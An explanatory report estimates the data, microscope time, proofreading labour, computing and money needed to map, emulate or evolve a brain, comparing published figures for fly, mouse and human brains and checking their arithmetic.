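# Estimating the effort needed to map a brain, emulate one, or evolve one in simulation

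## The three routes and how their costs are counted

Several proposals for building human-level intelligence are based on the human brain. One begins by recording the brain's complete wiring in a map called a connectome. Whole brain emulation goes further and would run a faithful copy of a brain as software. In evolutionary simulation, programmers would repeat the brain's evolution on a computer and wait for intelligence to appear again. Nobody has done any of this at human scale, but researchers have published estimates of the effort required, measured in exabytes of microscope images, years of human labour, dollars and arithmetic operations. Most of these estimates multiply a handful of numbers together, so it is possible to examine each number and see which one matters.

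A connectome is a record of every neuron in a nervous system and every synapse (junction) between them, but it does not think. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in the Oxford roadmap *Whole Brain Emulation*, placed a complete scan and a database of brain parts on the lower levels of a scale of achievements, and did not count either as an emulation. The gap between a connectome and an emulation can be wide. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists have had its wiring diagram since 1986. Yet Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, noted that nobody had built a simulated worm that behaves like the real one across a wide range of contexts. Five years later the best models reproduced some specific behaviours, according to Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*.

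A connectome shows the brain's wiring, and the main thing it leaves out is how each part behaves. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons gives the example of how fast a neuron recovers after firing. A modeller has to set that value for each digital neuron, ideally from recordings of living cells. A connectome is therefore mainly an input to emulation, so adding the full cost of a human connectome to the full cost of a human emulation probably counts the scanning twice.

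Emulation copies a working brain, so the people copying it need not know why it works. Sandberg and Bostrom argue that a database of the brain's low-level parts, plus the local rules by which those parts change from moment to moment, would be enough in principle. They concede that in practice some understanding is needed to decide which data to collect and how to test the result.

Evolutionary simulation needs no scan. A programmer would set up a population of simulated creatures with nervous systems, let them reproduce with variation, and favour the ones that do well, for as many generations as it takes. The resulting design need not resemble a human brain. Almost all the effort is computation, since the computer must run a great many nervous systems, most of them tiny, over a very long simulated history. For a connectome, most of the effort goes into microscopy and correcting the traced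 neurons. An emulation requires that work too, plus the computing needed to run the copy.

### What counts as a copy

Everyday speech treats "simulation" and "emulation" as synonyms. In work on brains they differ: a simulation matches the outward results of a system, while an emulation also matches the internal causes of those results. Sandberg and Bostrom put this formally. Take a system whose state at time t is x(t), and which receives inputs I and produces outputs O:

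x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), and O(t) = g(x(t)).

The rule f carries the system from one state to the next, and g turns its state into behaviour. A second system, with its own rules F and G, simulates the first if the same inputs and nearly the same starting state lead to the same outputs, within some tolerance. It emulates the first if F is also the same rule as f, give or take a relabelling of the states. (The "simulation" in evolutionary simulation has only its ordinary meaning.)

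Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model may imitate the writer's style and opinions very well, but it will most likely invent a childhood memory if asked about one the diary never mentions. An emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the memory, or report that there was none.

A simulation can take any shortcut that preserves the output, so the brain's machinery doesn't set a minimum for the computing it needs. An emulation has to reproduce that machinery. Carlsmith, writing for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated how much computing would suffice to perform the brain's tasks, whatever happens inside the computer. People often compare his figures with estimates for emulation, but his figures are for the less demanding goal of matching the brain's performance.

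The formal definition is too demanding if taken strictly, because even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, meaning that a tiny difference in starting state grows until the model and the original behave quite differently. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a softer standard, that the model's errors should be smaller than the brain's own noise. The model may then diverge from the original brain, but only into behavior that the brain might have produced itself.

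An emulation must match the brain's internal processes down to some level of detail, but nobody proposes to track every atom. The roadmap assumes scale separation, which means that at some level between the atom and the whole brain, the larger and slower processes do not depend on the particulars of what happens below. One can model a laser's light accurately without following its individual atoms, and a computer's logic without following the currents in its circuits. Turbulent fluid has no such separation, so predicting its large swirls requires modeling the small ones too.

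If the brain is like the laser, a modeller could replace, say, the chemistry of a synapse with a short rule for how strongly it passes on a signal. If the brain is like turbulence at every level, whole brain emulation is infeasible, as Sandberg and Bostrom acknowledge. They also cite an experiment in which stimulating individual neurons influenced an animal's sensory decisions, which suggests that modelling only large groups of neurons may not be enough. The cut-off could still be at the single cell or lower, and where it falls among the roadmap's eleven levels of detail enormously changes the computing power needed.

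### Neurons, synapses and tissue

A neuron is a cell that sends and receives signals. Branches called dendrites collect signals from other neurons, and a long fibre called the axon carries the neuron's own signal away from the cell body. The cell has a small voltage across its membrane. When this voltage reaches a threshold, channels in the membrane open and the voltage briefly jumps. This jump, called a spike, travels down the axon to the synapses, the junctions with other cells. At a typical synapse, the spike can release chemicals that cross a narrow gap and slightly raise or lower the receiving neuron's voltage. Modellers often summarise the size of this effect in one number, the synaptic weight, which changes as the brain learns.

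The basic counts for three species, largely from Zanichelli and colleagues, are these:

| | Human | Mouse | Fruit fly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | about 86 billion | 63–70 million | about 140,000 |
| Synapses | 10^14 to 10^15 | no whole-brain total | over 50 million |
| Brain volume | about 1.2 million mm³ | 420–460 mm³ | about 0.04 mm³ |

Brain volume grows faster than the number of neurons from fly to mouse to human. A mouse has about 500 times as many neurons as a fly, but roughly 11,000 times as much brain tissue. From mouse to human, the number of neurons rises about 1,300-fold and the volume about 2,700-fold. A fly therefore has about 300 cubic micrometres of brain tissue per neuron, and a human about 14,000. Costs that follow volume, such as the number of images, therefore rise faster from fly to human than costs that follow the number of neurons, so extrapolating a cost requires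 first knowing which of the two it follows.

The usual estimate of 86 billion neurons in the human brain is less certain than it looks. It comes from a 2009 study of four male brains, which had a sample mean of 86.1 billion and a standard deviation of 8.1 billion. *Eighty-six billion and counting* (Goriely, 2024) reanalysed that study and found that, with only four brains, the 95% confidence interval for the true average runs from 73 to 99 billion. The only other whole-brain study Goriely could find that used the same counting method covered five elderly women, and its interval is 61 to 73 billion. Nobody has explained the disagreement, though sex, age, brain weight and undetected laboratory errors are all possible explanations.

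This hardly matters for cost estimates, because the top of the combined range is 1.6 times the bottom, or about a fifth of an order of magnitude (one order of magnitude is a factor of ten).

The number of synapses is less certain, and the usual low and high totals differ by a factor of ten. The best-measured part is the neocortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain, which has 164 trillion synapses, plus or minus 17%. But about 69 billion of the 86 billion neurons in the human brain are in the cerebellum, at the back of the brain. Estimators therefore tend to multiply the number of neurons by an average number of synapses per neuron. In *On human nanoscale synaptome*, Nowinski (2024) surveyed the literature and found published averages from 1,000 to 30,000. He then halves the product because every synapse belongs to two neurons and would otherwise be counted twice. Halving is correct only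 if "synapses per neuron" includes both incoming and outgoing connections. Authors do not always say whether they include both or only incoming ones, and this ambiguity alone can put an estimate off by a factor of two.

### Bytes, operations, labour and money

Five kinds of quantity appear in the estimates, and people regularly confuse them.

The "storage needed for a human connectome" can mean storage for images of the brain or for a table of its connections. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that images of a whole human brain, in blocks 10 nanometres on a side, would fill 2 to 2.8 zettabytes (a zettabyte is 10^21 bytes). Nowinski calculates that a table listing only which neurons connect to which, and in the larger versions also where, would take between 0.14 and 95 petabytes (a petabyte is 10^15 bytes). The images would need at least 20,000 times as much storage as the table.

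Estimates of computation use two units with similar names. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as an addition or multiplication, and a count of FLOP is a total, like kilometres driven. FLOP/s is a rate, like kilometres per hour. Estimates for running a brain are normally in FLOP/s and assume real time, so one second of computing produces one second of brain activity. Estimates for evolution are normally totals in FLOP.

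A rate in FLOP/s cannot be compared directly with a total in FLOP. Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to match the human brain's performance, given the right software. He also mentions that training ResNet-152, an image-recognition network, took about 10^19 FLOP. A computer running at 10^15 FLOP/s performs 10^19 operations in 10,000 seconds, which is under three hours. Over thirty years it would perform about 10^24, a hundred thousand times the training total. Whether the brain's total is larger or smaller than the network's therefore depends on how long the brain runs, which the rate does not determine.

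A simulation can also run slower than real time, which requires fewer FLOP/s for the same total FLOP. Schons reports that in 2024 a group at Fudan University simulated 86 billion highly simplified neurons at about 1/120 of real speed. The simulation covered some five minutes of brain time, so it must have run for about ten hours.

Labour is usually counted in person-years, where one person-year is one person working for one year. Hiring more people finishes a project sooner but leaves the total person-years roughly the same, whereas better software can eliminate the labour.

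Money is the least stable of the five because it depends on wages and hardware prices at a given date. Even at one date, the price of computing speed varies between machines. Carlsmith (2020) gives a price of about $10,000 for a single V100 graphics chip, which runs at 10^14 FLOP/s, and about $1 billion for the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku, which runs at 4×10^17. Per unit of speed, Fugaku cost 25 times as much. Its budget included development work, while the chip's price leaves out the memory, networking and building a large machine needs. An estimate in dollars should include the kind of machine it assumes.

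### Multiplying uncertain factors

Nobody can measure the effort needed for a project that has never been done, so estimators break it into factors that are easier to guess and multiply them. The course notes in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Art of approximation* (2008) demonstrate this with annual US oil imports. The lecturer's direct guess would have ranged from 10^6 to 10^12 barrels, but splitting the question into parts brought him within 10% of the true value.

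For brains, the calculation in AI Impacts' *A new approach to predicting brain-computer parity* is a compact specimen. AI Impacts is a research group that collects evidence about the future of AI, and it wanted the number of times per second that a signal crosses a synapse anywhere in the brain:

- synapses: 1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14
- spikes per neuron per second: 0.1 to 2
- product: 0.18 to 6.4 × 10^14 per second

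The highest synapse count is less than twice the lowest, a spread of a quarter of an order of magnitude. The highest firing rate is twenty times the lowest, a spread of 1.3 orders of magnitude. Nearly all the uncertainty in the answer therefore comes from the firing rate, and an exact synapse count would barely reduce it. The group also used the firing rate of neurons as a stand-in for the rate at which synapses transmit spikes, which nobody had managed to measure, and the range does not include the uncertainty this adds.

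AI Impacts multiplied low by low and high by high, and so got a range whose ends differ 36-fold. That treats both factors as wrong in the same direction at once. If the errors are independent, they will often partly cancel. The arithmetic is easiest on a logarithmic scale, where multiplying numbers becomes adding their logarithms and a factor of ten becomes one step. Independent errors that add up in this way combine as the sides of a right-angled triangle do, by squaring, summing and taking the square root. Suppose two factors are each typically off by one order of magnitude in either direction. Their product is then typically off by

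√(1² + 1²) ≈ 1.4 orders of magnitude,

which is a factor of about 26. Simply adding the two errors would have given 2 orders, a factor of 100. In the synapse example the same rule gives √(0.25² + 1.3²) ≈ 1.3, hardly more than the firing rate contributes alone.

MIT OpenCourseWare compares splitting an estimate into factors to a random walk, in which random steps carry the walker less far than the same steps in a straight line, and concludes that more subdivision is better. That holds only while each new piece is easier to guess than the whole. Four factors each uncertain by half an order of magnitude give a product uncertain by one order, but if each is uncertain by a full order, the product is uncertain by two, and a single guess might have been better.

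Independence is the condition that fails most often. Two errors with a common cause shift the estimate in the same direction, and in the worst case they add up to the full 2 orders of magnitude.

Collecting many estimates to gain confidence runs into the same problem. Carlsmith lists nine, published between 1989 and 2017, that all multiply synapses by firing rate and assign a small unit of computation to each spike arriving at a synapse. They range from about 10^12 to 10^17 units per second. Averaging them on a logarithmic scale would cut the typical error to a third if they were independent, but they share a method, and Carlsmith points out that if it is wrong, none of them is a good guide. In a 2005 estimate, the futurist Ray Kurzweil allowed 1,000 calculations per arriving spike to cover interactions among signals within the dendrites. If something like that is necessary, most of the nine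 are too low by around three orders of magnitude, and adding a tenth estimate made the same way would not reveal the error.

An error shared by two estimates matters less when the aim is to compare them. Someone might estimate both the labour of checking a human connectome and the computing needed to run the emulation by scaling up from 86 billion neurons. If the true number is 70 billion, both estimates are 23% too high, but their ratio is unchanged.

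## Imaging a whole brain: data volume and microscope time

To map a brain's wiring, a laboratory first preserves the tissue chemically, then images all of it finely enough to follow each neuron. The images consist of voxels, small blocks of tissue that each get a single brightness value. The amount of data is therefore

data = (tissue volume ÷ voxel volume) × bytes per voxel.

For a human brain the calculation runs:

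- tissue volume: 1.2 million mm³, which is 1.2 × 10^24 cubic nanometres
- volume of a voxel 10 nm on each side: 1,000 cubic nanometres
- number of voxels: 1.2 × 10^21
- data at two bytes per voxel: 2.4 × 10^21 bytes, or 2.4 zettabytes

Zanichelli and colleagues' range of 2 to 2.8 zettabytes corresponds to human brains of 1,000 to 1,400 cm³. They round a mouse brain up to 500 mm³, which gives 5 × 10^17 voxels and one exabyte (10^18 bytes) of data. Abbott, Bock and colleagues had given the same total for the mouse, a million terabytes, in *The Mind of a Mouse* (2020).

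Most of the uncertainty comes from voxel size, because doubling a voxel's side length cuts the data to an eighth. *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics* (Collins, Huffman and Koene, 2024) assumes 18 nm voxels with one byte each. Its total for a human brain is about 0.2 zettabytes, a twelfth of 2.4 zettabytes. The larger voxels account for a factor of 5.8 and the single byte for a factor of 2.

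| Voxel side | Bytes per voxel | Mouse brain | Human brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 nm | 2 | 1 exabyte | 2.4 zettabytes |
| 18 nm | 1 | 0.086 exabytes | 0.21 zettabytes |
| 25 nm | 2 | 0.064 exabytes | 0.15 zettabytes |

### Why the voxels must be so small

Synapses are fairly large by these standards, at 200 to 800 nm across, but it is hard to work out which neurons they belong to. The thinnest axons are only about 50 nm wide, and they can run from the top of the brain to the lower spine. On the receiving side, many synapses sit on dendritic spines, which are small knobs joined to a dendrite by a narrow neck. The 2008 Oxford roadmap put the finest spines at about 50 nm too. If the neck is missing from the images, the synapse is still visible, but nobody can tell which neuron it connects to.

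A 50 nm axon is five voxels wide with 10 nm voxels but only two with 25 nm voxels, which leaves little room for noise when another axon is pressed against it. Small errors also accumulate. With images 20 nm apart, one millimetre of axon passes through 50,000 images. If the chance of losing the axon between one image and the next is 1 in 50,000, the chance of following it for the whole millimetre is about 37%.

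Zanichelli and colleagues report that researchers usually ask for 10 to 20 nm per voxel. Collins and colleagues set their limit at 18 nm for cubic voxels, or 13 × 13 × 46 nm for elongated ones. They call these best cases, since tracing also depends on staining, contrast and how many slices the laboratory loses or damages. Going from 10 to 20 nm cuts the data volume by a factor of 8, while differences in brain size change it by a factor of 1.4.

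### Checking the total against real datasets

Researchers have now imaged several cubic-millimetre samples, so the calculated data volume can be checked against real datasets. The best-known sample is a piece of human temporal cortex removed during epilepsy surgery, which teams at Harvard and Google imaged and traced. Its volume is about 1 mm³, less than a millionth of a brain, and Marini (2024), in *Mouse brain research is helping us better understand human minds*, gives the size of the dataset as 1.4 petabytes. Multiplying by 1.2 million gives 1.7 zettabytes for a whole brain, 30% below the calculated 2.4 zettabytes.

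The agreement is partly luck, because two differences mostly cancel. The voxels in the sample measured 4 × 4 × 33 nm, about half the volume of a 10 nm cube, so there were nearly twice as many as there would have been at 10 nm. But 1.4 petabytes is only about 0.7 bytes per voxel, and the calculation assumed two.

Other samples have similar data densities. The New York Times (2025) reported 1.6 petabytes for a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex. Januszewski (2023), in *Google Research embarks on effort to map a mouse brain*, expected 25 petabytes from 10 to 15 mm³ of mouse hippocampus, or 1.7 to 2.5 petabytes per cubic millimetre. At these densities, imaging a whole human brain would produce between 1.7 and 3 zettabytes. Januszewski's own figure for a human brain, "as much as a zettabyte", looks slightly low by comparison.

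The 2008 roadmap estimated 10^21 bytes, or one zettabyte. It assumed voxels of 2.5 × 2.5 × 50 nm, which are about a third the volume of a 10 nm cube, and compression to roughly a quarter of a byte per voxel. Here too, the larger number of voxels is offset by the smaller number of bytes per voxel. These estimates all agree to within a factor of three, which is unusually close for a project of this kind.

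### Compression, and the size of the wiring list

Zanichelli and colleagues also write that a human connectome would need storage "on the order of 1 Peta to 100 Exabytes". Their estimate of 2 to 2.8 zettabytes is at least twenty times larger because it is for raw images, while the lower range depends on how far software compresses them. The best method they cite shrinks electron microscope images 128-fold without harming the later tracing of neurons, and 2.4 zettabytes divided by 128 is 19 exabytes. Backups would double or triple that.

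So demonstrated compression puts the total in the upper part of their range. Reaching the bottom of the range, one petabyte, would require compressing 2.4 zettabytes by a factor of 2.4 million, far more than any image method achieves. One petabyte is only realistic if the project discards the images and keeps a list of connections.

Each synapse's entry in that list must contain the numbers of the sending and receiving neurons. Giving each of 86 billion neurons its own number takes 37 binary digits, or just under five bytes, so an entry needs about ten bytes. With 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the list takes up 1 to 10 petabytes, which is within the range Nowinski calculated and roughly a million times smaller than the images. Adding each synapse's position would about double the list's size.

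Compression well beyond 128-fold may be possible. In *Towards 1000-fold Electron Microscopy Image Compression for Connectomics*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained one neural network to replace each image tile with a small grid of codes, and a second to rebuild the tile from them. At the highest compression setting, a tile of 1,024 × 1,024 pixels becomes a grid of 32 × 32 codes. Each code has 256 possible values and fits in one byte, so about a million bytes become about a thousand.

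The rebuilt images look much worse at that setting. On a scale where 1 means identical, similarity to the original falls from 0.98 at 16-fold compression to 0.46 at 1,024-fold. But compression preserves the features that matter for wiring better than it preserves texture. Software that detects synapses was 93.9% accurate on human cortex images compressed 512-fold, compared with 94.1% on the originals. Cell outlines were about as accurate at 256-fold as at 16-fold.

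These tests involved outlining cells in single images, though, not following axons through thousands of images, where rare mistakes matter most. The network also sometimes fills in faint or broken membranes, which Yang and colleagues consider a benefit because it stops software from merging neighbouring cells. But the repaired membrane is a guess based on other images, and a wrong guess would be hard to detect once the original image was gone.

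Whether to keep the images depends on what the map is for. The 2008 roadmap suggested tracing the neurons as the scan proceeds and discarding each batch of images afterwards, so that only the latest slices need to be stored. Zanichelli and colleagues think early projects should keep enough raw data to show structures inside cells, since nobody yet knows which details an emulation needs. At the 2023 price of $11 per terabyte that Collins and colleagues use, disks for all 2.4 zettabytes of uncompressed images would cost about $26 billion, while disks for 19 exabytes would cost about $200 million. The uncompressed images would also take up about 15% of the world's estimated digital storage capacity in 2025.

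### Microscope time

Storing the data is easier than collecting it. An electron microscope builds up an image by sweeping a beam of electrons over a thin slice of tissue, and even the fastest machines are slow for something as large as a brain. The most advanced type in Zanichelli and colleagues' 2025 survey splits its beam into 91, each covering about 40 million voxels per second, for a combined burst speed of 3.6 billion. Downtime and sample changes reduce the average over months to 100 to 200 million voxels per second.

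At the upper figure, twenty machines working on a mouse brain would take

5 × 10^17 ÷ (20 × 2 × 10^8) ≈ 1.25 × 10^8 seconds,

or about four years. That is 79 machine-years, where one machine-year is one microscope running for a year. For a human brain the same rate gives

1.2 × 10^21 ÷ (2 × 10^8) = 6 × 10^12 seconds,

which is about 190,000 machine-years. To finish in ten years, a project would need 19,000 of these microscopes. Collins and colleagues give a price of about $4 million for an older version with 61 beams, so the purchase alone might come to $76 billion. Maintenance costs about as much again every three to five years, which would add $150 to 250 billion over the decade.

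Imaging has been slower in practice. A 61-beam microscope took 326 days to image the 1 mm³ human cortex sample. At that pace, one machine would need 438 years for a mouse brain and 1.05 million years for a human brain, over five times the estimates above. The gap arises because the sample was imaged with smaller voxels, which nearly doubled the number to record, and at about 67 million voxels per second, a third of the assumed rate. Zanichelli and colleagues say elsewhere that imaging a mouse brain in five years would take 40 to 50 of the 91-beam machines, or 200 to 250 machine-years, about three times their other figure. It seems reasonable to treat 190,000 machine-years as what a well-run facility might need for a human brain with 2025 equipment, and a million as what it would take at the pace laboratories have actually managed.

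Collins and colleagues estimate that 200 automatic cutting machines with wide blades could slice a human brain in 11.4 years, or about 2,300 machine-years. That is roughly 1% of the imaging time, although cutting slices without losing or folding them remains difficult.

The 2008 roadmap projected a much faster scan, taking less than four years. It assumed 1,000 microscopes with 1,000 beams each, every beam recording a million voxels per second, and described such machines as achievable within ten years. It also assumed that only a tenth of the brain would need the finest resolution, because coarser images would suffice for cell interiors and large bundles of axons. By 2025, microscopes had far fewer beams, but each beam was about 40 times faster than the roadmap had assumed. A 91-beam microscope exceeds the roadmap's forecast for a single microscope in bursts, but its average speed is at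 most a fifth of that forecast.

Running constantly at burst speed, 1,000 of the 91-beam machines would image a whole human brain at 10 nm in under eleven years. At their actual average speed, they would take 190 years, or 19 if the roadmap was right that imaging a tenth of the tissue is enough.

However many machines share the work, a deadline sets the total rate at which data must leave them. Imaging a human brain in one year at two bytes (16 bits) per voxel means moving

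1.2 × 10^21 × 16 bits ÷ (3.15 × 10^7 seconds) ≈ 6 × 10^14 bits per second,

or 600 terabits per second. Compressing the images 128-fold as they come off the microscopes would reduce this to about 5 terabits per second. Zanichelli and colleagues do not expect this to be a fundamental obstacle, because Google has demonstrated 13,000 terabits per second within a data centre. Recording thirty colours instead of shades of grey would multiply the load by thirty, to 18,000 terabits per second before compression. A colour scan would therefore depend on compression in a way that a grey one does not.

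### Electron, expansion and X-ray microscopy

Existing electron microscopes are too slow for a human brain, so researchers are also working on two other ways to take the images. In expansion microscopy, a laboratory soaks the tissue in a gel that swells in water and stretches the tissue with it, by a factor of 4 to 24 in each direction in the methods discussed here. An ordinary light microscope, which normally blurs anything smaller than about 250 nm, can then show details that were originally much finer. X-ray microscopy uses intense beams from a synchrotron, a type of particle accelerator. These beams can pass through several cubic millimetres of tissue, so this method needs far fewer cuts.

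The table compares some leading examples. The speeds are averages for one machine, and several are conversions from the published times and voxel sizes.

| Method | Voxel size (nm) | Million voxels per second | Machine-years, mouse | Machine-years, human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electron, 61 beams (measured) | 4 × 4 × 33 | 67 | 438 | 1.05 million |
| Electron, 91 beams (estimate) | 10 × 10 × 10 | 200 | 79 | 190,000 |
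| Electron, beam deflection (projected) | 3.6 × 3.6 × 45 | 130 | 200 | 490,000 |
| Expansion, LICONN (short run) | 9.7 × 9.7 × 25.9 | 17 | 390 | 940,000 |
| Expansion, light sheet (hypothetical) | 12.4 × 12.4 × 30 | 730 | 4.7 | 11,400 |
| X-ray, SYNAPSE (cannot show synapses) | 300 × 300 × 300 | 620 | less than 0.01 | 2.3 |

The beam-deflection microscope is a cheaper electron design, at about $500,000. It steers its beam across nine neighbouring areas before the sample has to move, which eliminates eight of every nine mechanical movements. Collins and colleagues calculate 140 machine-years for a mouse, but that appears to assume continuous running. The table instead uses the designers' expectation that the machines would run 65% of the time. This design provides more imaging per dollar than the multi-beam machines, even though each microscope is slower than the estimated speed of the 91-beam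 machine.

In 2025, LICONN became the first method to show that light microscopy can support the tracing of every neuron in a block of mammalian brain tissue. Its developers expanded mouse cortex about 16-fold and imaged around 0.001 mm³ in 6.5 hours with a standard light microscope. They resolved details of about 20 nm across the image and 50 nm in depth, and their tracing was about as accurate as with electron microscopy. LICONN records only a quarter as many voxels per second as the 61-beam electron microscope did, but each voxel covers more than four times as much tissue, so the two image tissue at about the same rate. This comparison somewhat favors LICONN, because a run of a few hours leaves out the breakdowns and delays of a year-long project.

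It also gives molecular information, which electron microscopy mostly lacks. Its developers attached fluorescent labels to particular proteins and imaged them in the same tissue, which let them tell synapses that excite the receiving neuron from those that inhibit it. A modeller needs this information, so a slower scan with labels could be more useful than a faster one without them.

Faster light microscopes exist, but expansion increases the volume they have to image. Expanding tissue 24-fold in each direction multiplies its volume by 24³, or 13,824. Collins and colleagues cite a microscope that uses a thin sheet of light to image a cubic millimetre in 9.4 minutes. After 24-fold expansion, the same piece of brain would take 90 days. The much better figure in the table comes from a sharper light-sheet microscope that would need only 4.5-fold expansion. Its developers image one layer of gel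 at a time, then remove it with ultraviolet light to reach the tissue below.

Nobody had put that combination together when Collins and colleagues made the estimate. The actual experiment used 2-fold expansion, which was too coarse for some dendrites and synapses. Researchers also had no reliable way to cut expanded tissue into blocks, and a human brain expanded 24-fold would be over 3.5 metres long. These gaps make the figure of 11,400 machine-years a poor basis for a budget, though it is still a good reason to develop the method.

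Labels might eventually reduce the resolution a scan needs. If each neuron carried its own mixture of coloured proteins, software could recognise it on both sides of a blurred or missing stretch. Using 40 nm voxels instead of 10 nm ones would cut the data 64-fold. However, a system published in 2025 uses 18 proteins, and imaging each one separately would multiply the data by 18, so the total would shrink less than fourfold. Collins and colleagues note that nobody has measured how much coarser the voxels could be.

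X-ray imaging is fast mainly because its voxels are so large. SYNAPSE, a collaboration of roughly ten synchrotron facilities in the Asia-Pacific region, plans to image a human brain at 300 nm and has reached 1 mm³ per minute. At that rate, a human brain would take 2.3 years. A 300 nm voxel has 27,000 times the volume of a 10 nm one, so imaging the brain at 10 nm with the same number of voxels per second would take about 60,000 years. The next phase aims for 0.2 mm³ per second, which is twelve times faster, but at the same resolution.

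In small samples, X-rays have done much better. One group imaged frozen tissue in a radiation-resistant resin and resolved details smaller than 40 nm, enough to see individual synapses. Finer detail requires a larger dose of radiation, which damages the tissue, and the theoretical limit for frozen samples is around 10 nm. X-ray images also contain little molecular information so far. Zanichelli and colleagues mention a proposal to expand the tissue before the X-ray scan, which could let a SYNAPSE-like facility resolve synapses, but the proposal remains theoretical.

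Of the three methods, only electron microscopy has produced complete brain maps so far. UIC Today's *Super-fast microscopes may help researchers map entire mouse brain* describes a team in Chicago that is trying to speed it up by adapting photoemission electron microscopy, which uses light to knock electrons out of the whole surface at once instead of sweeping a beam across it. Access is also a limit, since only a handful of facilities own several fast electron microscopes. The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026) describes Davi Bock's attempt to widen that access. Bock's laboratory took 21 million images for the fruit fly connectome, and a human brain would need about 600 trillion images of the same size and sharpness.

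## Tracing the neurons: labour, computing and money

In a finished scan, every neuron appears as thousands of outlines, one in each image it passes through. Turning the scan into a connectome takes four steps: lining up the images, working out which outlines belong to the same cell, finding the synapses and correcting the mistakes. Computers do almost all of the first three steps, but people still do much of the correcting. In most estimates for a mouse brain, the correcting costs more than everything else combined, including the microscopes.

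The images have to be aligned before tracing because software follows an axon by looking for it in nearly the same place in the next image. Slices stretch and shift, so a program has to warp each image to fit its neighbours. Zanichelli and colleagues call misalignment a dominant cause of later tracing errors, and report that the best methods leave as few as 0.06% of image pairs misaligned. At that rate, a millimetre of tissue, which takes 50,000 images, would have about 30 misaligned pairs.

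The next step is segmentation, in which a neural network assigns every voxel to a cell. One type, the flood-filling network, starts from a single point and spreads outwards, adding neighbouring voxels that it classifies as part of the same object. Before such software existed, people traced neurons by hand, which took an average of 11.2 hours per neuron in an early fly dataset. At that speed, tracing the 139,255 neurons proofread by FlyWire, the project behind the female fly connectome, would have taken about 780 person-years of 2,000 hours each. UKRI's *First map of every neuron in an adult fly brain* puts the labour spent correcting the software's output at 33 person-years, so automation eliminated about 96% of the work.

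Other networks detect the synapses. They found 523 million in a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex, and in the fly, software also assigned a likely chemical messenger to most neurons. Missing a synapse usually does less harm than a tracing mistake, because two connected neurons often share several synapses and the map still shows the connection if one is missed.

### Splits and merges

Segmentation software makes two kinds of error. A split error breaks one neuron into pieces, and a merge error joins parts of different neurons. If the software splits an axon near the cell body, every synapse beyond the break is no longer linked to its neuron. A merge creates a false neuron with the connections of both cells, and if one of those cells is also merged with a third, the false neuron gains that cell's connections too. Programmers can make the software join pieces less readily, but this usually produces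 more splits as it reduces merges.

Correcting these errors is called proofreading. To fix a split, a person looks at the loose end of a fragment and finds the piece that continues it. To fix a merge, the person finds the false junction and cuts there.

Long axons take more work to proofread because errors accumulate with length. At one error per millimetre, an axon with 100 millimetres of branches needs 100 corrections. Finding the errors also takes time, because a missing side branch may leave no obvious gap and the proofreader has to inspect the whole trunk. Researchers told Zanichelli and colleagues that mammalian neurons are much harder to proofread than fly neurons, which are smaller and have simpler shapes.

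### The Wellcome estimate for a mouse

The best-known estimate for a mammal comes from *Scaling up connectomics*, published in 2023 by the Wellcome Trust, a British research funder. It estimates that manually proofreading a whole mouse brain would take about 100,000 person-years with the technology of the time. *Scaling up connectomics* also recommends a complete mouse connectome as a goal for the next 10 to 15 years. Finishing the proofreading within ten years would take 10,000 full-time workers, so the goal depends on cutting the labour drastically.

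Several writers have passed on the report's cost estimates, and their versions differ. The most detailed is by Payne (2024), in *A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains*, written for E11 Bio, a non-profit that is developing a way to avoid most proofreading:

- imaging: $300 million over five years
- alignment and segmentation: $400 million a year for two years, or $800 million
- proofreading: $7 to 21 billion over 7 to 15 years

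Payne also says proofreading would cost $2 billion a year. Over 7 to 15 years, that would come to $14 to 30 billion, which does not match the total. Schons gives the same $7 to 21 billion, with $200 to 300 million for imaging and up to 17 years for the whole project. Asimov Press' *Barcoding Brains* gives the estimate as about 15 years and $10 billion. Zanichelli and colleagues cite the same report for a proofreading cost of "upwards of $1 billion".

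Wages could account for most of the difference between $1 billion and $7 billion. Dividing $7 to 21 billion by 100,000 person-years gives $70,000 to $210,000 per person-year, a plausible cost for trained staff in a rich country. Zanichelli and colleagues assume that a project can outsource the work for $10 an hour, or $20,000 a year. At that wage, 100,000 person-years would cost $2 billion. The estimates are therefore easier to compare in person-years than in dollars.

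Payne writes that proofreading makes up more than 95% of the total cost, but in his breakdown it is 86% at the low end and 95% at the high end.

### Three hours per neuron or forty

A mouse has about 70 million neurons, so the Wellcome estimate works out at

100,000 × 2,000 hours ÷ 70 million ≈ 2.9 hours per neuron.

Zanichelli and colleagues give a much higher number for pyramidal neurons, a common type of cell and the main long-range one in the cortex. A specialist told them that correcting the local axon of one pyramidal neuron takes about 40 hours in the cubic millimetre of mouse cortex imaged by MICrONS, a US government programme. If every mouse neuron took 40 hours, correcting the whole brain would take 1.4 million person-years.

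The table applies this and other published rates to all 70 million neurons.

| Source of the rate | Hours per neuron | Person-years for a mouse |
|---|---|---|
| Female fly brain, average over all neurons | 0.5 | 17,000 |
| Wellcome's mouse estimate | 2.9 | 100,000 |
| Human cortex sample | over 3.5 | over 120,000 |
| Fly neurons traced by hand | 11.2 | 390,000 |
| Mouse pyramidal neuron, local axon only | 40 | 1.4 million |

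Truckenbrodt, who also works on brain mapping, gives 30 hours and £1,000 for a single neuron, which is close to the bottom row.

Much of the gap probably comes from the type of cell. Pyramidal neurons are a standard example of neurons that are hard to trace, and most neurons in a mammalian brain are much smaller. In humans, about 19% of neurons are in the cortex. If the share is similar in mice, and each cortical neuron takes 40 hours while the rest take as long as fly neurons, the average falls to 7.8 hours per neuron and the total to about 270,000 person-years.

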